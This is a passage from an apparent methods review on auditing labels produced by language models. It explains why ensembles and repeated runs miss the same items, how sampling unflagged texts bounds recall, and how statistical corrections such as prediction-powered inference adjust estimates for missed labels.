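Adding reviewers did not make the labels complete, since all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback (about 29% according to a caption in the paper). If each reviewer had independently caught 25% of the invalid feedback, all 14 would have missed only 1.8% of it (0.75¹⁴). Even if each had caught only 15%, all 14 would have missed 10%.

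A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues caught 30.9% by rejecting any feedback that at least four reviewers called invalid, but this also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. In 1,000 pieces of feedback, this rule would reject about 23 of the 75 invalid ones and 42 of the 925 valid ones, so most of the rejected feedback would be valid.

This kind of review can't find missing labels, because the reviewer sees only what the first model produced. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) describes a related difficulty in searching computer records for signs of an attack. A false positive names something specific, such as a suspicious file, that researchers can compare across models, but a miss often leaves no output to compare. In one set of results, only one of 37 false positives came from more than one model, so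 requiring two models to agree would have removed the other 36. That rule would also discard every real sign of an attack that only one model had found.

The second model has to search the original material to find omissions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested this approach on 150 known errors. Two reviews by the same model found 64 of them (42.7%), while one review by that model and one by a GPT model found 85 (56.7%). The reviews in the mixed pair found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common. If they had missed errors independently, they would have had only about 24 in common and found about 96 in total. Both reviews in the mixed pair actually missed 65 errors, so comparing the reviews would not have revealed those errors.

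### Asking the same model again

Repeated runs of one model are weaker evidence than labels from different models, because whatever caused the model's first error is still present in later runs. If a model has a 10% chance of recognising a particular sarcastic comment, it will almost certainly answer "no" in most of ten runs.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, model this statistically. Each item has its own probability of getting a "yes", and these probabilities vary even among items with the same true label. The more they vary, the more strongly repeated answers to the same item are correlated. The formula for effective votes applies again, with n as the number of runs and ρ as the correlation between them. As n grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, so extra runs soon add almost nothing.

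They had seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judge whether a proposed answer to a question matched the correct one. On the dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between runs ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten runs were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the largest model with the standard prompt, ten runs were equivalent to 1.34 ratings, and adding more runs could not raise that above 1.39.

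With that prompt, the most consistent model, Gemma 3 1B, was also the least accurate. The correlation between its runs was 0.885, but it accepted about 88% of the right answers and 79% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts were a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

In simulations where a single run was right about 86% of the time, taking the majority of ten runs helped only when the correlation was low:

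| Correlation between runs | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of the majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.50 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.75 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.90 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

Treating repeated answers as independent can also make a language model look more accurate than it is, because consistency then counts as evidence of accuracy. Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard statistical model that makes this assumption, and it underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and dataset.

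### What disagreement can find

Disagreement between models is still useful for finding difficult texts, as Nakamura and colleagues' results for political texts suggest. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, three models from different companies labelled 825 tutoring remarks that experts had also labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority label was. In an earlier trial, labels varied much more between models from different companies than between models from the same company. Telling a model to imitate particular experts produced little variation.

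In Kohli's data, when all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. On the other 681 items, the majority was right only about 63% of the time. Reading those items, two thirds of the data, could have uncovered 251 of the majority's 280 errors.

For a rare category, reading the disputed items takes less work but can leave many more of the errors undiscovered. In the protest example with independent misses, the two models disagree on 24 articles, all of which report protests. Reading them raises the number of protests found from 20 to 32. The other 18 protests are among the 968 articles that both models labelled "no". If the models miss exactly the same protests, there are no disputed articles to read, and all 30 missed protests remain undiscovered.

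## How should a set of labels be checked for what is missing?

When models overlook the same items, comparing their labels can't reveal the omission, so someone has to read a sample of the items without a label. Many researchers read only a sample of the labelled items and count how many of the labels are right. This gives the precision but no information about recall, because every missed item is among the unlabelled ones.

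### What a sample without misses can rule out

Suppose a model labels 10,000 texts for one category and flags 200 of them. A reader checks all 200 and finds that 190 are right, so precision is 95%. Recall is 100% if none of the other 9,800 texts belong in the category, but only 10% if 1,710 of them do. The reader can't tell which is true by checking only the flagged texts.

The reader then draws 300 of the unflagged texts at random and finds no misses. If a share m of the unflagged texts were misses, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when m is 1%. So with 95% confidence, at most about 1% of the unflagged texts are misses. The "rule of three" is a shortcut that gives the same upper limit as 3/n after n readings without a miss. But 1% of the 9,800 unflagged texts is 98, so recall could still be as low as 190 / (190 + 98), or 66%.

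| Unflagged texts read, with no miss found | Upper limit on the share of misses | Misses this allows | Lowest recall this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 294 | 39% |
| 300 | 1% | 98 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 | 87% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 95% |

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that such a small sample may contain no relevant documents and so misleadingly suggest perfect recall. A single miss among the 300 would have lowered the estimated recall from 100% to 85%, because it would represent about 33 misses among the 9,800. The lower limit would have fallen to 55%.

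The same arithmetic shows how much reading a given claim requires. If T is the number of correct labels and U the number of unflagged texts, showing that recall is at least R takes about

n = 3 × (U / T) × R / (1 − R)

readings without a miss. For a recall of 90%, that is about 1,400 texts in the example. The size of the collection doesn't matter in itself, since U and T grow together, but the rarity of the category does. If the model had flagged only 20 of the 10,000 texts and been right about 19, the formula would ask for over 14,000 readings, which is more texts than there are.

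Lawyers who search company records for evidence had this problem long before language models. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in that field on samples of 2,399 documents. A sample of that size is enough to estimate elusion, the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. In the first example, finding no missed items in a sample of 2,399 would show that recall is at least 94%. If there were only 19 correct labels, the same result would show only that recall is at least 60%.

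A simple random sample from the whole collection is even less informative. If there are 98 misses, 300 texts drawn from all 10,000 will contain about three of them, along with about six texts that the model flagged correctly. The margin of error for a share of all texts is at most six percentage points, but recall would be estimated from only about nine texts, so its margin would be more than 30 points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors and commentators for quoting a sample's margin of error as though it also applied to recall.

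Less rare categories have a milder form of the same problem. About 13% of the job postings in Farahat's study were remote. The model missed over half of those, but a random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses.

### Reading from every group

A better design is to divide the items into groups, read a random sample from each, and read more where misses are likely. Farahat's procedure starts with a written rule for what counts, including borderline cases such as whether a job is remote if the employee can work from home two days a week. It groups the items by whether the model flagged them and by anything else known about every item that might predict a miss, such as a keyword, the model's own probability, the length of the text or a second model's label. A pilot of 150 to 300 items, with at least two from each group, shows roughly where the errors are. A second round of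 reading concentrates on the groups that contribute most to the uncertainty.

Suppose 800 of the 9,800 unflagged texts contain a suspicious keyword. The reader checks 200 of those and 300 of the rest:

| Group | Texts | Read | Belong to the category | Texts each reading stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 190 | 1 | 190 |
| Unflagged, with keyword | 800 | 200 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
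| Unflagged, without keyword | 9,000 | 300 | 1 | 30 | 30 |

The category contains an estimated 300 texts, so recall is 190 / 300, or 63%. Without the weights, the reader would have estimated from the 21 misses in 500 unflagged texts that 4.2% of all 9,800 were misses, and put recall at 32%.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of such weighting, from an audit of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. Two rounds of labelling by language models had agreed on 1,400 tasks. Reviewers checked 90 of these, sampling more heavily from the tasks labelled as inconsistent. They found two wrong labels, an unweighted error rate of 2.2%. Both were among 25 tasks sampled from a group of 149, so the weighted error rate is (149 / 1,400) × (2 / 25), or 0.85%.

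In the keyword example, a rough 95% interval for recall runs from 52% to 81%. About 80% of the variance comes from the 9,000 texts without the keyword, where each miss found in the sample represents an estimated 30 misses. With so few misses found, the usual formula also understates the uncertainty, and the lower limit could well be below 50%.

Large groups of labels that seem clean often account for most of the uncertainty in an estimated error rate. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports an audit of the reference answers in a test where models turn questions into database queries. Reviewers read all 73 answers that an earlier check had flagged as suspect and found 40 defective, but they only sampled the other groups. Their estimate of the overall defect rate had a 95% interval of 12.2% to 22.8%, and three quarters of the variance came from the group that no earlier check had examined.

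Reading only the suspicious items would therefore be a mistake, even though it finds more misses per hour. A standard rule, Neyman allocation, divides the readings among groups in proportion to N × S, where N is the size of a group and S is how much the errors vary within it. For a simple count of misses, S is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of misses in the group. In the example, about 160 of the 500 readings would go to texts with the keyword and 340 to the rest. A text with the keyword would still be over five times as likely to be read as one without it.

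If the pilot finds no errors in a group, S appears to be zero and the rule would assign no more readings to that group. Farahat avoids this by replacing the observed error rate with the limit of 3/n. The most important group in that study contained 28,500 unflagged postings without any keyword for remote work. After the first readings, up to 3.3% of them could still have been remote. None of the 336 postings eventually read was remote, which lowered the limit to 0.9%, or about 250 postings. That is small compared with the roughly 4,500 remote jobs in the data. In the 10,000-text example, a similar number of readings without errors could not rule out that a third of the category was missing.

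Every item needs a known chance of selection above zero, as Dell and Rambachan stress. An item's weight is 1 divided by that chance, so a group that nobody samples cannot be weighted. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that without random sampling, the labels establish only a range for accuracy, because the unread items could all be right or all be wrong. The range is wide when most items are unread. The paper uses a model's confidence only to form the groups, and selection within each group is random, so poor confidence scores make the estimate less precise but not biased.

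With two rounds of sampling, an item's total chance of selection is 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are its chances in each round. An item with a 5% chance in the first round and a 10% chance in the second has a 14.5% chance overall, so it stands for about seven items.

### Letting a stronger model search first

A second model can greatly reduce the work of searching for misses, provided people also check a random sample of what it leaves unmarked. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, software that removes signs of race from police reports. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision without seeing this information. bc2 uses GPT-4.1 to find names, mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour, and the researchers had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, look for anything it had left in. Because the two models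 might overlook the same things, people also labelled a small stratified random sample, which the researchers used to adjust GPT-5.5's results.

By this estimate, 3.3% of the redacted reports still contained at least one detail that the law requires to be removed. Counting a report as a failure for a single such detail is a strict standard, and it also makes misses easier to measure. Before redaction, 98.2% of the reports contained at least one of these details, so the misses weren't scattered among thousands of reports that never had any.

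Prosecutors' offices that used bc2 in 2025 reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7% of the reports it processed. Walia and colleagues' figure comes from a different set of reports, which they selected as likely to contain information that needed redacting. But people who come across misses during other work probably notice fewer than a reviewer who is looking for them.

### What readers should not see

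People who see a model's label tend to accept it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowd workers, some made with a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made workers feel more confident but didn't make them faster, and the workers' labels shifted towards the model's. The model's F1 on some labels was up to 0.56 higher when measured against annotations made with suggestions than against those made without them. An audit in which people approve the model's output can therefore hide most of the errors it was meant to find.

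Readers shouldn't know which group an item comes from either. If they know that the model left a text unflagged, they may expect to find nothing and read it less carefully. Shuffling flagged and unflagged items together and showing only what a first-time annotator would see avoids this. Reviewers for *Governance by Evidence* (2025), an audit of 1,000 scientific papers from a collection of 19,405, saw the source text and the legal passages they needed, but not the AI's labels or reasons. Sometimes readers can recognise a group from what is missing, so reviewers for *Certified Against Which Oracle?* saw no model answers for comparison, because one of the groups had none.

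If labels will be used to study an outcome, annotators shouldn't see that outcome while labelling. Farahat's human annotator labelled 200 job postings with the salaries visible and later labelled them again with the salaries hidden. The chance of labelling a job remote rose with salary about three times as steeply in the first round as in the second. The 95% interval for the difference in slopes was 0.01 to 0.18, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. A language model that labelled the same postings with and without salaries showed no such effect.

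Hiding the outcome can also remove the evidence for the label. Farahat at first deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, but in 6% to 12% of postings this also deleted the statement about remote work. In a line such as "Location: 100% Remote. Pay rate: $40/hr", only the amount should be deleted.

Careful annotators also miss things, and showing them a model's labels after they have made their own judgements can help. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order when annotators inferred facts about speakers from what they said. The model's answers included some inferences the annotators had overlooked, such as that an Italian speaker who said "This doesn't look vegetarian!" was vegetarian. A project that does this should keep the judgements made before and after annotators see the model's answers. The earlier ones show what people find on their own, while the later ones are probably more complete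 but no longer independent of the model.

Comparing the labels of two independent readers also shows how clear the rule is. Farahat's two readers, a person and a language model, agreed on only 67% to 73% of postings at first, mostly because they differed on what counts as remote. These disagreements were resolved with one written rule rather than case by case, and postings that gave no information were marked as undetermined. Reporting recall twice, counting the undetermined items first as members of the category and then as non-members, shows how much recall depends on them.

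### Labelling a small subset completely

If items can have several labels, people need to check some randomly chosen texts against every category, without seeing suggested labels. In *ABCD-LINK*, Basch, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025) did the equivalent for links between sentences. A sentence in a peer review might be linked to several sentences in the paper it comments on, and a sentence in a news article might be linked to sentences in other articles that report the same fact.

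The paper compared two ways of suggesting links. One was a search program that ranks sentences by similarity, and the other added a language model that chose from the program's results. In the main study, annotators accepted or rejected the suggestions. For peer reviews, they accepted 78% of the links that both methods suggested and 56% of those that only the language-model method suggested. These rates might seem to favor keeping only the shared suggestions.

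To measure recall, one of the researchers picked sentences at random and searched all of the other document for every sentence related to each. The researcher stopped after finding 102 links for the reviews and 80 for the news articles, about a tenth as many as in the main study.

| Links kept | Reviews: precision | Reviews: recall | News: precision | News: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the language-model method | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
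| Suggested by both methods | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Keeping only the shared suggestions would have lost about three quarters of the links in the reviews. Even the better method missed four in ten links. Annotators could not have discovered this by accepting and rejecting suggestions, because they never saw most of the sentence pairs.

With about 100 links, the margin of error for recall is at least ten percentage points, and links from the same document aren't independent. The subset may also be incomplete, because only one person read the documents and could have missed some links.

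That person took 11 hours to find the 102 links in the reviews, or over six minutes per link, and 5 hours to find the 80 in the news articles. In the main study, an annotator needed about 15 minutes to judge the suggestions for a pair of documents, so all 20 review–paper pairs would have taken about five hours. The person searching without suggestions spent most of the extra time understanding the paper and making sure they had not overlooked any sentence.

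For ordinary multi-label data, checking 100 texts against 20 categories takes 2,000 decisions, which is enough for a usable estimate of recall over all the categories together. But a category that applies to 2% of texts will appear only about twice in that sample, so measuring its recall requires the grouped sampling described above. Each category's results should have their own interval, and if that interval runs from 20% to 90%, the category's recall should be treated as unknown.

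### Finding out why the labels are missing

Once a reader knows which categories have low recall, the next step is to find out whether the model, the codebook or the reference labels are causing the problem. Tai and Li propose an audit for projects that already have reference labels. It uses one set of labelled texts to find problems and a held-out set to test the solutions. For the news reports of political violence in Pakistan, the first set had 573 texts and the second had 1,045, spread over 12 categories.

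The audit starts by calculating precision, recall and F1 for each category. It selects the category with the lowest F1 if that score is clearly below the next lowest, and the category with the largest difference between precision and recall if that difference is clearly not zero. A difference is clear if its 95% interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the texts, excludes zero. Government attacks on civilians had the largest difference between precision (0.85) and recall (0.46), with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.23 to 0.56. The fallback category "other" had the lowest F1, at 0.40.

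This rule is too narrow for checking completeness because it selects only the largest difference. Recall was also clearly below precision for riots, threats of violence and guerrilla attacks. The rule never selected threats of violence for review, yet the model found only 56% of them in the held-out texts, although every threat label it gave was correct. Reviewing every category with recall clearly below precision would be safer.

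Next, a table of reference labels against model labels shows where the missing items went. The model had labelled 24% of the government attacks on civilians as government attacks on armed groups and 14% as violent demonstrations. A researcher then reads five to ten texts for each pattern of errors and asks whether the codebook settles the case:

- If the codebook clearly supports the reference label, the model made the mistake, and a better prompt or model may help.
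- If it supports the model's label, or similar texts have different reference labels, the reference labels are at fault.
- If it is vague or contradicts itself, the researcher rewrites the rule, provided that the same flaw explains most of the texts read.

Some cases need a new decision about what the category should mean. Tai and Li keep these separate because changing the concept is more than fixing the wording.

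They left the rule for government attacks on civilians alone, since the reference labels were inconsistent. But they rewrote "other", which had covered anything that didn't fit elsewhere, so that it said when the label applies. They also changed the rule for assassinations, which had included any body found with bullet wounds, to require some sign that the killer had singled out the victim. These are the results on the held-out texts:

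| Category | F1 with the original codebook | F1 with the revised codebook | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.535 | +0.031 to +0.185 |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.771 | +0.005 to +0.090 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 | −0.027 to +0.088 |
| Average of all 12 categories | 0.731 | 0.734 | −0.011 to +0.017 |

Recall for "other" rose from 0.42 to 0.53, and recall for riots rose from 0.66 to 0.74, although nobody had edited the entry for riots. The average barely moved, partly because recall for government attacks on civilians fell from 0.33 to 0.26, so the model found about six fewer of the 78 cases. Some of these may not be mistakes, because the reference labels are inconsistent. A team that cared about this category would need to correct those labels before it could tell whether the revision had made the model's labeling worse.

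A second test used the codebook for politicians' statements about European summits. The model overused the fallback label "descriptive", which is meant for statements that give nobody credit or blame. Under one rule, any statement about what Europe "must" or "should" do was descriptive, but under another, a statement could give credit for future actions. Tai and Li resolved the conflict by making such statements descriptive only if they credit no one in particular. On held-out texts, recall for statements that share credit with others rose from 0.53 to 0.64, while recall for "descriptive" fell from 0.67 to 0.59. The average F1 rose from 0.651 to 0.679.

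The samples contained similar numbers of texts from most categories, which makes rare categories easier to study but distorts precision. In the first set of summit statements, 29% were descriptive, compared with 60.5% in the full collection. Precision for that label was 0.59 and recall was 0.82. At the same error rates, a sample with the full collection's proportions would give a precision of about 0.84, and the difference that prompted the review would disappear. The review was still worthwhile because the model had labeled 24% of the non-descriptive statements as descriptive. But anyone who screens for differences between precision and recall should first weight the results to match the full collection.

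The repairs also depend partly on the model. Tai and Li developed the changes with Llama-3.3-70B, and those for the Pakistan codebook also helped Gemma-4-31B. A further change to the summit codebook, based on Gemma's errors, raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's average by 0.035. A team that switches models therefore has to repeat the test. A higher score means only that the model reproduces the reference labels better. Tai and Li suggest that a stronger test of the new rules would be to have independent people apply both versions.

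### What the checks cost, and when precision is enough

Finding the cause of a problem requires reading fewer texts than measuring its size does. When Tai and Li repeated the first steps with only 20 labelled texts per category, they identified the same main problems in at least 96% of 200 trials. Showing that a new rule works requires more texts. The improvement should be about 2.8 times its standard error. If the rule corrects d texts without causing new errors, that ratio is √d, so d must be about 8. If the flaw affects 8% of a category's texts, the test needs about 100 texts from that category.

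Measuring recall is usually the part of the check that takes the most time. At one minute per text, checking the 200 flagged texts in the first example would take a little over three hours, and reading 1,400 unflagged ones would take about 23. Estimating an effect can require even more checking. Farahat calculates that estimating the pay gap between remote and other jobs with a standard error of 0.03 would require 2,100 to 3,000 audited postings with the original labels, or about 1,500 with labels that missed fewer remote jobs. The number of audited postings needed doesn't depend on how many the model labels, so the audit becomes a smaller share of the cost as a project grows.

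Some projects don't need most of these checks. If a researcher only wants correct examples of a category, for instance to quote in an article, it doesn't matter how many others the model missed. Checking precision is enough, as long as nobody later treats the unlabelled texts as negatives.

When every item gets exactly one label, checking a sample of the assigned labels can be enough to find what is missing, because an item missing from its correct category will appear as a wrong label in another. The sample has to cover every category, including the fallback category, such as "other", which may contain most of the misses.

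The reader can also calculate recall if a reliable outside source gives the total. If official records show that 300 of the 10,000 texts belong to the category, and the reader has confirmed 190 of the model's labels, recall is 63%, and the reader doesn't need to search the other 9,800 texts. However, the total doesn't show which items are missing or whether they differ from the ones found.

Farahat suggests that checking precision alone may be enough for a regression when misses are about as common as false positives and the missed items have outcomes similar to those of the found ones. But a researcher can only tell whether these conditions hold by reading some of the unflagged items.

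## Can statistics correct for missing labels?

Once an audit has shown how often a model misses items, a researcher can correct totals, averages and regression results for the misses. The correction doesn't show which items the model missed, so it is little help to someone who needs individual labels, for instance to train a classifier. It also needs a sample of expert labels, and any mistakes the experts made carry over into the corrected result.

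### Correcting a percentage

The simplest correction is for prevalence (θ), the share of all items that belong to a category. If a model has recall r and wrongly labels a share f of the items that don't belong (its false-positive rate), then on average

measured share = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) applies it to social media. Pinterest's system has a language model label a daily sample of posts, then estimates what share of views went to posts that break a given rule.

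Suppose that 5% of news articles report a protest, and that a model identifies half of these articles but also wrongly labels 0.5% of the others as reporting one. The measured share is 0.5 × 5% + 0.005 × 95%, or 2.975%, which is too low because the model misses far more articles than it wrongly adds. Putting this figure into the second formula gives (0.02975 − 0.005) / (0.5 − 0.005) = 5%, the true share.

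When a category is very rare, false positives matter more. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of views break the rule, recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, so the measured share is 0.19%, almost twice the true share. Even with a recall of only 50%, the measured share would be too high, at 0.15%.

False positives and missed labels cancel out when the true share θ equals f / (1 − r + f). The measured share is too high when θ is below this value and too low when θ is above it. The value happens to be about 1% for both the protest model and the 90%-recall model.

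In practice, r and f are estimates. If the protest model's recall is estimated from 100 protest articles and its false-positive rate from 1,000 others, the corrected 5% has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. In the rarer case, with 1,000 harmless posts, the corrected share would have a standard error of about 0.1 points, as large as the share itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 points would take about 124,000 posts that people had confirmed as harmless.

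For this reason, Pinterest puts most of its checking effort into negatives. It normally reports the uncorrected share. It applies the formula when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of that share, or when the model's bias gets close to the smallest change the system is meant to detect.

Recall also has to be remeasured whenever the model changes. In one policy area, Dobi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 points below a single professional reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above. For a category with a prevalence of 5%, an 18-point rise in recall, the difference between the two models, would raise the measured share by 0.9 points even if the content stayed the same.

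### Adding what the experts found

A single recall figure for the whole collection can also create false differences between groups. Suppose protests make up 5% of the articles in each of two newspapers, but the model finds 60% of them in one and 40% in the other. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the measured shares are 3.5% and 2.5%. Correcting both with the average recall of 50% gives 6% and 4%, which doubles the false gap from one percentage point to two.

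Other methods avoid this by working with the differences between expert and model labels on individual items. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with a model that labels every item and experts who label a random part. For an average, the researcher then calculates

estimate = average model label on the other items + average of (expert label − model label) on the items both labelled

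Suppose the protest model flags 300 of 10,000 articles and experts read 1,000 at random. In those 1,000, the model flagged 30 articles, 25 of them correctly, and missed another 25. The expert labels add 25 protests and remove 5, so the average difference is 20 / 1,000, or 2 percentage points. The model flagged 3% of the other 9,000 articles, and adding 2 points gives the correct 5%.

With n items labelled by both and N by the model alone, the 95% confidence interval is

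estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

In the example, the interval runs from 3.9% to 6.1%. The experts' 1,000 labels alone would give 3.6% to 6.4%. Experts would have to label about 1,450 articles to get the narrower interval without the model, so the 9,000 model labels add about as much precision as 450 more expert labels.

Adding a poor model's labels can make the confidence interval wider than using the expert labels alone. For a rare category, the variance of the differences between expert and model labels is roughly the share of items that the model missed or wrongly flagged, while the variance of the expert labels is roughly the share that it missed or correctly flagged. The misses add equally to both, so the model's labels help only if more than about half of the items it flags belong to the category.

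*PPI++* (2023) fixes this problem by giving the model's labels less weight when they are inaccurate. With the best weight, the total information is worth

effective number of expert labels = n × (n + N) / (n + N(1 − ρ²))

where ρ is the correlation between expert and model labels. Dell and Rambachan recommend this formula for planning a sample. In the protest example, ρ² is 0.40 and the result is about 1,560. Even if the model labelled millions more articles, it would never exceed 1,000 / (1 − 0.40), or about 1,670. A model that misses half the protests can therefore save only a limited amount of expert work.

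*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the correction also assumes the model's labels don't depend on the experts' labels. If a researcher rewrote the prompt until the model did well on those same 1,000 articles, the model would probably make fewer mistakes on them than on other articles, and the correction would be too small.

### The same idea for regressions

Design-based supervised learning, proposed by Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, gives every text a corrected value that can serve as the outcome in a regression:

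1. The language model labels every text.
2. Experts label a random sample in which each text has a known, non-zero chance π of selection.
3. The researcher trains a statistical model, g, to predict the expert's label from the language model's label and anything else known about the text. Each text gets its prediction from a version of g that was trained on other texts.
4. Each text gets the value g + (R / π) × (expert label − g), where R is 1 if an expert read it and 0 otherwise.
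5. The researcher runs the regression on these values.

In the protest example, 250 of the 9,700 articles the model didn't flag report protests, so g is about 0.026 for an unflagged article. Experts read a tenth of the articles, so π is 0.1.

| Unflagged articles | Number | Value of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert found a protest | 25 | 9.766 | 244 |
| Expert found no protest | 945 | −0.234 | −221 |
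| No expert read it | 8,730 | 0.026 | 227 |
| Total | 9,700 | | 250 |

The value of 9.766, which would make no sense as a label for one article, is that high because the article also represents about nine others that no expert read. The total here would be 250 whatever the value of g, so the method works even with very biased labels. A better g only makes the estimate more precise.

The values are also right on average within each newspaper, so a regression comparing the two newspapers would on average find no difference. This kind of correction can also fix results like the understated pay gap for remote jobs.

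Researchers sometimes average the labels before using them. For instance, they might use the yearly share of articles about economic uncertainty to explain how companies behave. Dell and Rambachan advise first correcting each year's average with expert labels. This removes the model's systematic errors and leaves random ones, which a standard regression technique can handle.

### What happens without a correction

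Even highly accurate labels can need correction. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals based on labels that were 90% accurate contained the true regression result only 40% of the time.

Labels can be mostly accurate and still give the wrong share of texts in a category. In a made-up example, two groups of 1,000 texts each contain 200 that belong to the category. The model makes 100 errors in each group, all misses in the first and all false positives in the second. Its accuracy is 90% in both groups, but the measured shares are 10% and 30% instead of 20%.

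Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change conclusions in real data. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science research and had 18 models label the texts, using several prompts for each task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each, they checked whether the model's labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels about whether the difference was statistically significant.

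| Source of the labels | Invented effects | Missed effects | Effects in the wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The rate of invented effects is a percentage of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference. The rates of the other two errors are percentages of the hypotheses for which human labels did show one. The overall risk weights the two groups equally, and it was about 31% for the best models.

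Every model missed real effects more often than it produced false ones. False positives in both groups can also hide a difference, so a missed effect doesn't necessarily come from missed labels.

Random labels hide nearly every real effect but rarely create a false one. GPT-4o's labels created false effects more than three times as often, so its errors must have differed between the groups.

Some of these conclusions may not be wrong, because the human labels also come from limited samples, and a result just short of significance can become significant after a few labels change. When human labels gave a p-value close to 0.05, model labels produced a false effect in up to about 70% of cases. But Baumann and colleagues checked how much uncertainty in the human results affected their estimates and found the estimates largely stable.

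The models are also old now, but better ones may not remove the risk. Increasing Llama 3.1's size from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered its overall risk only from 36.6% to 31.6%, and on one task the risk was 50% even with an F1 score of 0.93.

Researchers can also get the result they want by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%.

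Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2026) found the same problem with congressional bills and financial headlines, according to Dell and Rambachan. Changing the model or the prompt altered an estimate's size, significance and even direction.

Their framework distinguishes between using a model to predict something and using its labels to measure a concept. How the model arrives at its answers may not matter for prediction, but researchers measuring a concept need expert labels to learn what errors the model makes and correct for them. Different models should then give similar estimates, so the choice of model matters less.

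### What the corrections cost

The corrections reduce false effects but make analyses miss more real ones. When Baumann and colleagues combined human and model labels without a correction, they found false effects in 30% to 38% of cases where there was no real effect. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced this rate, as did confidence-driven inference, a related method that has experts label more of the texts the model is likely to have mislabelled. But with these corrections, the rate of missed real effects rose by up to 60 percentage points.

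Much of this loss is unavoidable, because the uncorrected intervals were too narrow. Suppose a researcher has 5,000 articles from each of two newspapers, and 6% of the articles in one and 4% in the other report protests. If experts read all 10,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4 percentage points, and the two-point gap would be easy to detect. With 1,000 expert labels and the protest model, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and the researcher would miss the gap more often than not, even though the interval is valid. Treating the model's labels as expert labels would make the standard error small again, but the estimate would be biased.

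Baumann and colleagues found that expert labels alone did better on average than any method that also used model labels. With 1,000 expert labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20%. With 100, the rate of invented effects was about 10%. In theory, adding model labels with the best weight should not make large samples less informative, so the result may reflect how these methods behave in small samples.

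In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result. They compared prediction-powered inference, design-based supervised learning and expert labels alone on four datasets, with labels from four models. They measured how far each method's regression coefficients were from those obtained with expert labels for every text, rather than counting significant results.

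On average, both corrections came closer than expert labels alone, and design-based supervised learning usually did best. But on a misinformation dataset, it did worse than both the other correction and expert labels alone at every sample size, and Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not explain why. Both corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because a coefficient can be closer to the truth on average and still fall short of significance. They also differ in scope, since one covers 37 tasks and the other four datasets. Together they suggest calculating the result twice, once with the correction and once from the expert labels alone. If the correction barely narrows the confidence interval, the model's labels add little information.

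Dell and Rambachan suggest that a couple of hundred expert labels are often enough for a yes/no question if the model is reasonably accurate. A couple of hundred is too few for a rare category. In the protest example, 200 labels would contain about ten protests, and the estimate of 5% would have a margin of error of 2.4 points.

### Can several models replace the experts?

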